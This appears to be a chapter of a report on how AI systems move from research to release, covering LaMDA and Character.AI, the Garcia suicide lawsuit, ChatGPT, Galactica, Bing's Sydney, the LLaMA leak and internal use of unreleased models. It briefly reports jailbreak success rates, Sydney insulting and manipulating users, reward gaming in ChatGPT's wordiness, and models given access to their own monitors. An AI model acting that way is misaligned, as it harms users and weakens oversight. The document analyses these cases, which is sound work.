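In May 2025 DeepMind announced that Google's data centers had been using a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve for more than a year, and that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule was ordinary code that engineers could read before they installed it. In December 2025 Google's cloud business began to offer AlphaEvolve to selected customers, and Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that tests now ranged from data center optimization to quantum computing. Because the whole system moved from research to internal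 use and then to customers, Google had something concrete to review at each step.

### What a reviewer could have inspected

The route from poker to reasoning models had no handover at which anyone could have checked safety, because no company had to copy a file or install a program. A reviewer who examined Libratus in 2017 would have found a poker strategy and a search method for games with hidden information, neither of which appears in DeepSeek's training recipe. The finding that carried over was that computing at the moment of decision could help more than using a much larger model. Research on Go supported the same conclusion, so restricting the poker work would not have kept it secret. The assumption that safety will be reviewed can hold for a principle only if somebody examines each new system that applies it.

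R1 itself was easier to inspect because DeepSeek released its weights, but the result depends on whether the reviewer tests the model alone or with DeepSeek's external risk control system. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time alone and 4.3% of the time with the system. People who download the weights don't get that system automatically, and DeepSeek advises developers to add comparable protection. Reviewers would therefore learn little about the downloaded model by testing the protected service.

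Longer thinking time also makes models harder to review, because their abilities depend partly on how much someone spends to run them. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on Brown's 2026 lecture, recommends reporting performance together with cost, time and the number of attempts. Brown argues that current safety evaluations are "broken" because they typically spend less than $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million trying to use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He wants evaluators to project how dangerous abilities would grow with larger budgets. He adds that an ability costing $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year, making it available to many more people. Projections may also miss changes in behavior over long tasks. Brown says the only way to know for sure how a system will behave by the end of a month-long task is to run it for a month.

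## From Google's LaMDA to Character.AI

Google's executives refused to approve a public release of LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot. Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left Google in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released the chatbot service Character.AI in September 2022. By the time Character Technologies went bankrupt in October 2026, it had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

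### How Google trained Meena and LaMDA

De Freitas started LaMDA as a side project while he was an engineer at YouTube. His team first described it in January 2020, under the name Meena. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena as a language model with 2.6 billion weights. Google trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation, and it learned only to predict what someone would write next. To answer a message, it wrote 20 replies and sent the one it rated most probable.

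A chatbot can avoid talking nonsense by giving dull replies. Adiwardana and colleagues built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", and judges found that 70% of its replies made sense. They therefore also asked judges whether each reply was specific to the conversation, and averaged the percentages of sensible and specific replies. Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best other chatbot. Versions of Meena that were better at predicting real conversations also scored higher, which suggested that a larger model with more data would do better. The score didn't measure harm, although a filter removed potentially toxic replies.

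Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped develop the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion weights, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and other web text. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports measures of quality, safety and groundedness. Quality now included whether a reply was interesting, as well as sensible and specific. Safety was the share of replies that followed every rule on a list. Groundedness was the share of replies making factual claims that an authoritative source could support.

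To improve these scores, the team relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online:

1. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA for the quality data and 8,000 for the safety data. In some of the safety conversations, they deliberately tried to provoke it.
2. Other crowdworkers labeled each reply as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe.
3. The team fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these labels, so that the same network could both write replies and grade them.
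4. For each message, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies and dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It sent the one with the highest value of 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting), where each P is a predicted probability.

With invented numbers and a safety threshold of 0.90, the replies to "I have a job interview tomorrow" might look like this:

| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
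|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck!" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| "Good luck! What would you be doing there?" | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 3.89 |
| "Have a few drinks first to calm down." | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 4.15 |

The last candidate has the highest score, but the safety filter removes it before the ranking, so LaMDA sends the second.

For groundedness, crowdworkers looked up LaMDA's factual claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to imitate them by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answered. Fine-tuning improved every score of the largest model:

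| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning improved safety more than increasing the model's size did. With fine-tuning, a version with 2 billion weights scored 93.8% for safety, well above the largest model without it. But the safety test consisted of 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA, so a score of 95.2% means about 70 replies still broke a rule.

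The team also found that LaMDA could play a role with very little preparation. Judges found 91% of its replies consistent with the role of Mount Everest after a single opening line: "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?"

### Risks that the safety score missed

The safety rules prohibited, among other things, promoting self-harm, giving medical advice and describing sexual acts. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their score didn't capture harm that develops slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. This concern dated back at least to a 1976 book they cited by Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built one of the first chatbots. The team's safety conversations lasted only 5 to 10 turns, too short for such dependence to appear.

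"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" warned that people apply social expectations to human-like programs even when they know they aren't talking to a person, and may confide in a program that seems to confide in them. The paper left for future research LaMDA's potential to exploit users' trust or manipulate them. Google soon had an example in one of its own engineers, Blake Lemoine, who published conversations with LaMDA in 2022 and claimed it was sentient. Google said his concerns lacked merit and fired him for breaking its employment and data-security policies.

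### Why Google held back

The fullest account of Google's decisions is a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023, reprinted by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The Meena team asked for a limited release in 2020. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager for the chatbot, told the *Journal* that Google's leadership refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer later asked Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, build it into Google Assistant, and release a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't allow a public demo.

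Google had been more encouraging in public. When it presented LaMDA in May 2021, it said Assistant, Search and Workspace might use the technology, according to 9to5Google (2023). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper airplane.

Besides safety, Google executives worried about the company's reputation and the search advertising that brought in most of its revenue, employees and others familiar with the company told the *Journal*. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Since all these concerns favored waiting, the *Journal*'s report can't show whether safety concerns alone would have been enough to delay a release. Most of its sources were anonymous, although Google confirmed that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases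 "for various reasons".

Pichai personally asked the pair to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but didn't promise to release it. They left anyway and incorporated their company in November 2021. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google's spokesman told the *Journal* that their work had been interesting, but a prototype is still far from something people can safely rely on every day.

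Google changed its position after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. On February 6, 2023, it announced that it was testing Bard, a chatbot based partly on technology De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on, and on March 21 it opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain. Google said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. It also said LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, so Bard was probably better than the system Google had held back in 2020. But Google explained the release by citing public demand, not any safety standard that Bard had newly met, and its February previews still contained factual errors.

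### From research chatbot to companion

De Freitas and Shazeer certainly took their expertise with them, and anyone could read the LaMDA paper, which Google's researchers published two months after the startup was founded. The researchers called the paper "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'" and left production-ready versions for later. The question of whether the founders also took anything proprietary went to court.

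Character.AI made role-play its main feature. Users could talk to characters modeled on celebrities or fictional people, or create one by entering a name, a description and a definition, much as Google's researchers had used a greeting to make LaMDA play Mount Everest. Thoppilan and colleagues had tried to make replies interesting, but not to prolong the conversation. By contrast, Character.AI marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supports one of the plaintiffs. If so, the startup was advertising the human-like quality that the LaMDA paper had listed as a risk.

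Much of the public information about Character.AI's early safeguards comes from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024, after the death of her son. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarizes her allegations, which no court has tested at trial. The table compares them with the precautions in the LaMDA paper:

| | LaMDA research | Character.AI before the lawsuit |
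|---|---|---|
| Users | Crowdworkers and employees who had signed a consent form | The public, with an app-store rating of 12 and over until August 2024 |
| Age checks | Participants recruited for the study | None, Garcia alleged |
| Honesty about being a program | Participants knew that they were talking to a chatbot | Many characters insisted that they were real people, Garcia alleged |
| Medical advice | Against the safety rules | Some characters claimed to be licensed therapists, Garcia alleged |
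| Unsafe replies | A filter, and crowdworkers to label failures | No way to report problems or exclude indecent content, Garcia alleged |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Character.AI because it sets the researchers' own description of an experiment against a plaintiff's description of a product. Early versions of the site also carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. But such a notice offers limited protection if, as Thoppilan and colleagues warned, people respond socially even to programs they know are artificial.

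### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. According to the complaint, he became dependent on it within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His therapist didn't know about the app and attributed his difficulties to social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after talking with one of the characters.

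Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She argued that the app's design was defective and that the defendants had failed to warn families about it. In testimony to the US Senate in September 2025, Garcia (2025) also criticized chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue in May 2025:

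| Issue | Garcia's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, and a defective one | Yes, for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about ideas or expression in it |
| Is the chatbot's output protected speech? | No | Left open |
| Can Google be liable? | Yes, it helped to build the app and knew of the danger | The claims could continue |
| Did the defendants intentionally inflict emotional distress? | Yes | Claim dismissed |

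American product liability law developed around physical objects, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway distinguished the app from the words it delivered, drawing on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. Garcia could therefore bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas in a conversation.

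The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words, just as it protects video games and social media. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could defend its users' rights. But she found that the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they are. She didn't rule out that a fuller argument might succeed.

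In response, Character.AI told Futurism that the law takes time to adapt to new technology and that the court had not been ready to rule on all the company's arguments. The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) also reports that a spokesperson said the platform had measures to prevent "conversations about self-harm".

The claims against Google depended on how the technology had reached the startup. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if the startup had merely used LaMDA-like technology that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the first version of the startup's model, contributed intellectual property, and, from May 2023, supplied specialized cloud computing. In August 2024, Google licensed the startup's technology and rehired both founders in a deal that the complaint valued at $2.7 billion. By the time of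 the ruling, Shazeer was helping to lead work on Gemini.

Google answered that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it". In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer Matt Bergman called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the infrastructure, though the ruling only allowed him to try to prove that liability.

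In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others brought by families. They did not disclose the terms. The cases ended in settlement, so no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether its output was speech, or what Google had contributed.

### Limits on minors and the bankruptcy

Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company had introduced safety measures after Garcia sued, but this one removed the activity at the center of her complaint.

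After the settlement, the company still faced a lawsuit from Kentucky's attorney general. A less redacted version of that complaint became public in October 2026. It alleges that characters encouraged self-harm in conversations from 2025, some of them with children (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behavior and noted that the company had since added safeguards. A reporter's brief test can't show what happened a year earlier, or how the app behaves after months of use.

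Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy a few days later. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, pointed to significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits. On October 14, a coalition of state attorneys general told the Delaware bankruptcy court that any sale of the company, its product or its user data must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states reserved their right to object but had not yet opposed a particular sale. They wanted safety conditions attached before the chatbot and its users' private conversations could pass to another owner.

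### What Google's refusal achieved

De Freitas and Shazeer wanted to add LaMDA to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Google refused, which kept an unreliable chatbot away from those users for about three years. During those years, Google's researchers developed a safety filter, evaluated it, and documented several of its weaknesses.

However, the refusal applied only to Google's own system. The founders released a public product less than a year after incorporating, and Google's reviewers had no authority over it. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so Google couldn't keep the pair from building another chatbot. A startup also has less reputation and revenue to lose, so the refusal may have moved the first release to a company with less reason to wait.

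Capable chatbots would have reached the public even if the pair had stayed at Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Character.AI opened, and companion chatbots such as China's XiaoIce predated Meena. Keeping the pair at Google might have delayed Character.AI or led to a more cautious version of it. Google could also have granted their request to let outside researchers use LaMDA. That might have persuaded them to stay, and longer studies might have produced evidence about dependence before teenagers had access.

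De Freitas and Shazeer could have brought the safety work to Character.AI. They had co-written the paper that described the filter, the rules and the risk of dependence, but nothing obliged their new company to follow it.

Garcia's lawyers cited Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers as evidence that Google knew what Character.AI might do, and Conway accepted that this could support a claim of aiding and abetting. The ruling gives companies a reason to be careful about funding or supplying a former employee's startup, but it could also discourage them from putting their concerns in writing.

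## Releases labelled as research: ChatGPT, Galactica and LLaMA

While Google kept LaMDA from the public, other companies let anyone try their language models and called the releases research. Users who see that label might be more careful about relying on the system, but the developer might also decide that less testing is enough. If the developer tests less and users are no more careful, the label makes the release riskier.

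### Galactica's four disclaimers

Meta, which owns Facebook, released two research demos in 2022. The first, in August, was a chatbot named BlenderBot 3. Users in the United States had to confirm that they were adults and that they understood the chatbot was for research and entertainment and might say untrue or offensive things. Vice reported that it did say such things.

The second was Galactica, a language model for scientists, which Meta released in November. Its developers trained it on a curated collection of scientific writing instead of the open web, and Meta advertised that it could summarize research papers and solve equations. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the largest version scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a Google model more than four times its size scored 8.8%.

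Scientists who tried the Galactica demo found that it made up papers and attributed some of them to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote on Twitter that its answers were wrong or biased every time but "sounded right and authoritative". The demo's filters blocked all results for searches such as "racism" and "AIDS". Meta took the demo down on November 17, three days after announcing it, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

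A year later Ross Taylor, who had worked on Galactica, explained what went wrong in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. He said a team of eight had released a base model, which had not been further trained to answer people, "without checks". They had put four disclaimers about invented facts on the page and assumed that people would use it in good faith. They also wanted to see what scientists would ask, because real questions are useful for RLHF. The demo was therefore partly meant to collect data for a later product, much like OpenAI's beta of InstructGPT.

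The disclaimers were true but couldn't help much. A reader who knows that some citations are false still has to look up every one to find out which, so the tool saves no time.

Galactica remained available after Meta took down the demo. Meta said researchers could still get the model, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, wrote twelve days after the withdrawal that anyone could still use the code.

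### How OpenAI launched ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica. The company hadn't been sure it was worth releasing. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that about 50 friends and relatives of staff tried a prototype, and roughly 10% used it every day. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn for *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company turned to specialist chatbots for professionals, got stuck on those too, and went back to ChatGPT "almost as a Hail Mary".

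John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who argued for an early release, chose 30 November as the launch date two weeks beforehand. OpenAI announced ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "very much a research release" in tweets collected by Willison (2025). On the start screen, reproduced in *ChatGPT*, a user's notes on the service, OpenAI warned of incorrect and offensive output, asked people not to share sensitive information, and said the system was "not intended to give advice".

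Some well-known details of ChatGPT's launch are better supported than others. There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders presented the release internally as a "low-key research preview". Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* recounts that the phrase became a running joke among employees and that OpenAI's Liam Fedus used it publicly on the first anniversary.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that many employees who weren't directly involved in ChatGPT's launch, "including those in safety functions", didn't realize it had happened (quoted in Willison, 2023). Tech Policy Press describes their article as drawn from interviews with ten current and former employees. Other safety staff did take part. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, recalled that "everybody at OpenAI" had sat down and tried to break the model. Both accounts could be true if people tested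 it without knowing when it would go public, though Leike was probably also exaggerating.

The same article gives 100,000 as the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users, and attributes the pool to a single employee. That figure conflicts with The Verge's interviews, which describe a Slack poll where most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000 but somebody suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic. There may have been two polls. ChatGPT did reach a million users within five days, a figure that comes from a tweet by Brockman.

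Guesses about audience size matter for safety because a rare fault affects more people when the audience is larger. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000. Among 50,000 users, that would be five people, few enough for staff to read every complaint. If the team planned for 50,000 users but got a million, it would be 100 people.

### Did the label lower the bar?

The best evidence about OpenAI's preparations comes from Heaven's (2023) interviews with four of the people who made them, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. He concluded that the team did nothing different for this release, because it thought the standard it had set for earlier models was sufficient. Like those models, ChatGPT had gone through RLHF. Staff and outside groups also red-teamed the system, attacking it to look for failures, and OpenAI automatically filtered some kinds of unsafe content.

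Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that the team had found unwanted outputs, but only ones that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, also produced. "So in terms of risk, as a research preview", she said, "it felt fine." Schulman similarly remembered that ChatGPT only had to be somewhat more factual and safer than models already available, and that the company's "limited evaluations" suggested it was.

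Agarwal's remark is direct evidence that the research label helped make the risk seem acceptable. Still, she mentioned it alongside the comparison with GPT-3.5, and the team might have made the same decision under another label. I think the comparison is the weaker part of the reasoning. GPT-3.5 had mostly reached people through software developers, who chose what to build with it and for whom. ChatGPT went straight to the public, so a record of safe use by developers was only partial evidence that it would be safe.

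There is a decent case for releasing systems this way. A modest description should lower expectations, and the reaction to other chatbots suggests that expectations matter. Agarwal pointed out that a single factual error became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right. Public use can also expose faults that a small group of testers would miss. Schulman admitted underestimating how much users would probe ChatGPT's politics and said the team could have chosen its training data better had it known.

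But public use mostly showed OpenAI how serious ChatGPT's known problems were. Agarwal said that jailbreaks had not come as a surprise. OpenAI had already admitted in the launch announcement that ChatGPT was too wordy, and attributed this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers. This was a mild case of the reward gaming that its researchers had seen before. Users complained about the wordiness, and within weeks the company was adjusting the model.

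Users also showed little sign of treating ChatGPT as an experiment. Kahn reports that in the first 24 hours people used it to debug code, write recipes and do their homework. Before the launch, two of the friends testing the prototype, both company founders, were talking to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that early adopters were comfortable checking its answers, but that most people should be able to "rely on it like any other tool", which he said was not yet possible. Nobody tested the research label's effect by showing it to half the users and hiding it from the rest. It may have made some people more careful, but it evidently did not stop them from using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks.

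OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, but it opened a waiting list for paid access in mid-January 2023 and began selling a $20 monthly subscription in February. By March, OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal was calling ChatGPT a product.

### Bing's trials in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It offered this "new Bing" as a product preview, at first to a limited set of users, and had prepared it more thoroughly than a bare research demo. According to Microsoft (2023), the chatbot based its factual answers on highly ranked web pages and linked to them. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied possible harms and built ways to measure them.

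Within days the chatbot was insulting people. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

A user in India named Deepa Gupta had already reported such problems on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022. She wrote that a chatbot called Sydney had told her that she was "irrelevant and doomed" and that nobody would believe her if she reported it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what Roose and others saw. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing, and that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020.

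Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found another user on the forum who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed. The customer service representative who replied asked whether this was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the division responsible, first tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later accepted that his team had missed some cases. Scott was right that it took real users to find the fault, but Microsoft already had them, and nobody who could act on those users' complaints seems to have read them.

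A more serious dispute concerns which model those users were talking to. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft says that models above certain capability thresholds must go through a review before their first release, and that GPT-4 was one of the models reviewed. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that he had heard that Microsoft tested a new Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. In the NZ Herald's version of the story, Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the tests had used no OpenAI models.

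Later reporting has supported Kokotajlo's account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes Keach Hagey's book on Altman, which also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval and that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. *The New Yorker* reported much the same in April 2026. In a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulls the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting to ask whether she knows about "the breach" in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing there. The accounts may share some sources, and Madhyamam's report is second-hand, but a confirmation from Microsoft would outweigh its earlier denial.

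If so, the review assumption clearly failed, because a team went ahead without the companies' review board despite a rule about when to use it. The people in India using the search engine had no reason to think they were testers.

American users of the preview didn't know which model they were using either. Microsoft revealed only in mid-March that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). By then the company had capped the length of conversations because very long ones seemed to confuse the model.

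| | BlenderBot 3 | Galactica | ChatGPT | New Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Research demo | Demo of a research model | "Research preview" | Product preview |
| Warnings | Users had to accept that it might be untrue or offensive | Four disclaimers | Start screen: errors, bias, no advice | Notice that mistakes were possible |
| Access | Adults in the US | Anyone | Anyone who signed up | Limited at first |
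| Safety work | Filters on replies | Topic filters, no checks on the base model | RLHF, red-teaming, limited evaluations | Study of harms, answers based on search results |
| Outcome | Offensive and untrue statements | Offline after three days | A million users in five days, then a paid product | Hostile replies, then a cap on conversations |

All four systems produced the kinds of output their developers had warned about. The developers largely controlled what happened next because each system ran on its company's own computers. Meta could switch Galactica off, Microsoft could shorten Bing's conversations and OpenAI could retrain ChatGPT.

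### LLaMA and the research-only licence

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organizations. The licence seemed more restrictive than a research label because applicants had to agree not to use the models commercially. Meta decided on each request individually and gave approved applicants the weights for models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that the models beat GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests.

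A week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. With BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. According to CyberScoop, someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's page for the project.

A takedown request can remove a file from a website, but there was no central copy for Meta to remove. The weights run without contacting Meta, so it couldn't shut them off or track who was using them. They are also easy to store. At two bytes per weight, the 7-billion-weight version takes up about 14 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte loses some accuracy but shrinks the file to about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and hobbyists had LLaMA running on laptops within days. Searching for exact copies wouldn't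 have worked for long either, since any fine-tuning changes the weights.

Others soon built new models on LLaMA. In mid-March a group at Stanford released Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600. At the end of the month, researchers from several universities announced Vicuna, fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

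Both groups took the licence seriously. Stanford barred commercial use of Alpaca, and the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to get the original weights from Meta and add the two together. But anyone with the leaked copy could add them too. The licence still restrained universities and companies that had something to lose, but it did little to stop anonymous users who had never agreed to it, and a ban on commercial use was unlikely to deter someone planning to use a model for fraud.

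Meta dropped the restriction in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The licence listed prohibited purposes and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Meta trained chat versions with RLHF and had people test them with adversarial prompts before release, neither of which it had done for the first LLaMA. The research release had received less safety work than the commercial one, even though its weights ended up equally impossible to recall. Meta also published untuned versions of Llama 2, so developers could still start from a model without RLHF.

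### Previews since ChatGPT

Companies kept using the phrase "research preview" after ChatGPT made it famous, but it came to mean a stage in a product's launch, similar to a software beta. OpenAI used it in February 2025 for GPT-4.5, which it first offered to subscribers paying $200 a month. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was a research preview for about three months that year before its general release.

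The research label no longer seems to exempt a release from testing, at least at OpenAI. The company published a safety report on GPT-4.5 the day it released the model, and the report included its usual tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. This makes sense if a model's capability triggers the review, as in the rules Microsoft described for its board with OpenAI. The Indian trial shows that a company can have such a rule and not follow it.

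Some previews in 2026 limited who could use the model, which ChatGPT's start screen never did. In April, Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only with selected partners, and cybersecurity companies used it to find and patch flaws before others could exploit them. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6 in a "limited preview" to a small group of partners. The Information reports that the US government had asked for this, and that Altman told staff it would be "approving access customer by customer".

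## Models used inside AI companies before release

In the limited previews of 2026, companies gave selected outsiders access to a model, usually after their own staff had been using it for weeks or months. If risk begins only at release, nobody needs to check the model during this internal use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) also counts a released model that staff run with extra abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The broader definition is more useful because staff and customers can use models with the same name that behave quite differently. For example, companies do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every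 request, including harmful ones.

Internal use ranges from ordinary office help to building the next model. An employee might ask a model to summarize a document or fix a bug. Meta used TestGen-LLM only inside the company, to improve the tests its engineers run on Instagram and Facebook code. At the far end, a model prepares training data, writes training software and runs experiments for its successor. To do this well, the model may need access to the company's code and computing clusters, and perhaps to the systems that monitor it.

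### How long models stay inside

Companies rarely announce when their staff start using a model. Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues pieced together a few cases from public documents:

| Model | Known time inside the company | Until |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | About six months | Public launch |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, which generates speech | More than a year | OpenAI made it public in early 2024 |
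| OpenAI's GPT-5 | At least three weeks | Public launch |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks | Announcement on April 7, 2026 |

The GPT-5 figure is the time METR had to test the model, and OpenAI's employees may have had access for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24. If later reporting is correct that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 on Bing users in India, the model's six months before release were not entirely internal.

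Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, might earn a company more by speeding up its research than by serving customers. Withholding the model would also prevent competitors from using it. The company Safe Superintelligence says its first product will be a superintelligence, which implies that it won't release any earlier models.

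Delaney and colleagues think the period of internal use before release has become shorter since GPT-4. Anthropic, however, decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, citing safety. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor with more safeguards.

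### Effects outside the company

An unreleased model can affect outsiders through what it produces. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could use. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on such proofs. The results mostly benefited mathematics, but they also gave outsiders a lot of work, because mathematicians had to check the remaining 400 or so manuscripts by other means.

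On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency also urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

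Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic explained part of what had happened in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses didn't affect the new US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

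The US government learned of the discoveries before the public did and advised the companies on what to disclose and when. The companies have not disclosed the affected algorithms, their methods, or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private conversations with the government to the summer, which would mean the public waited months for a warning.

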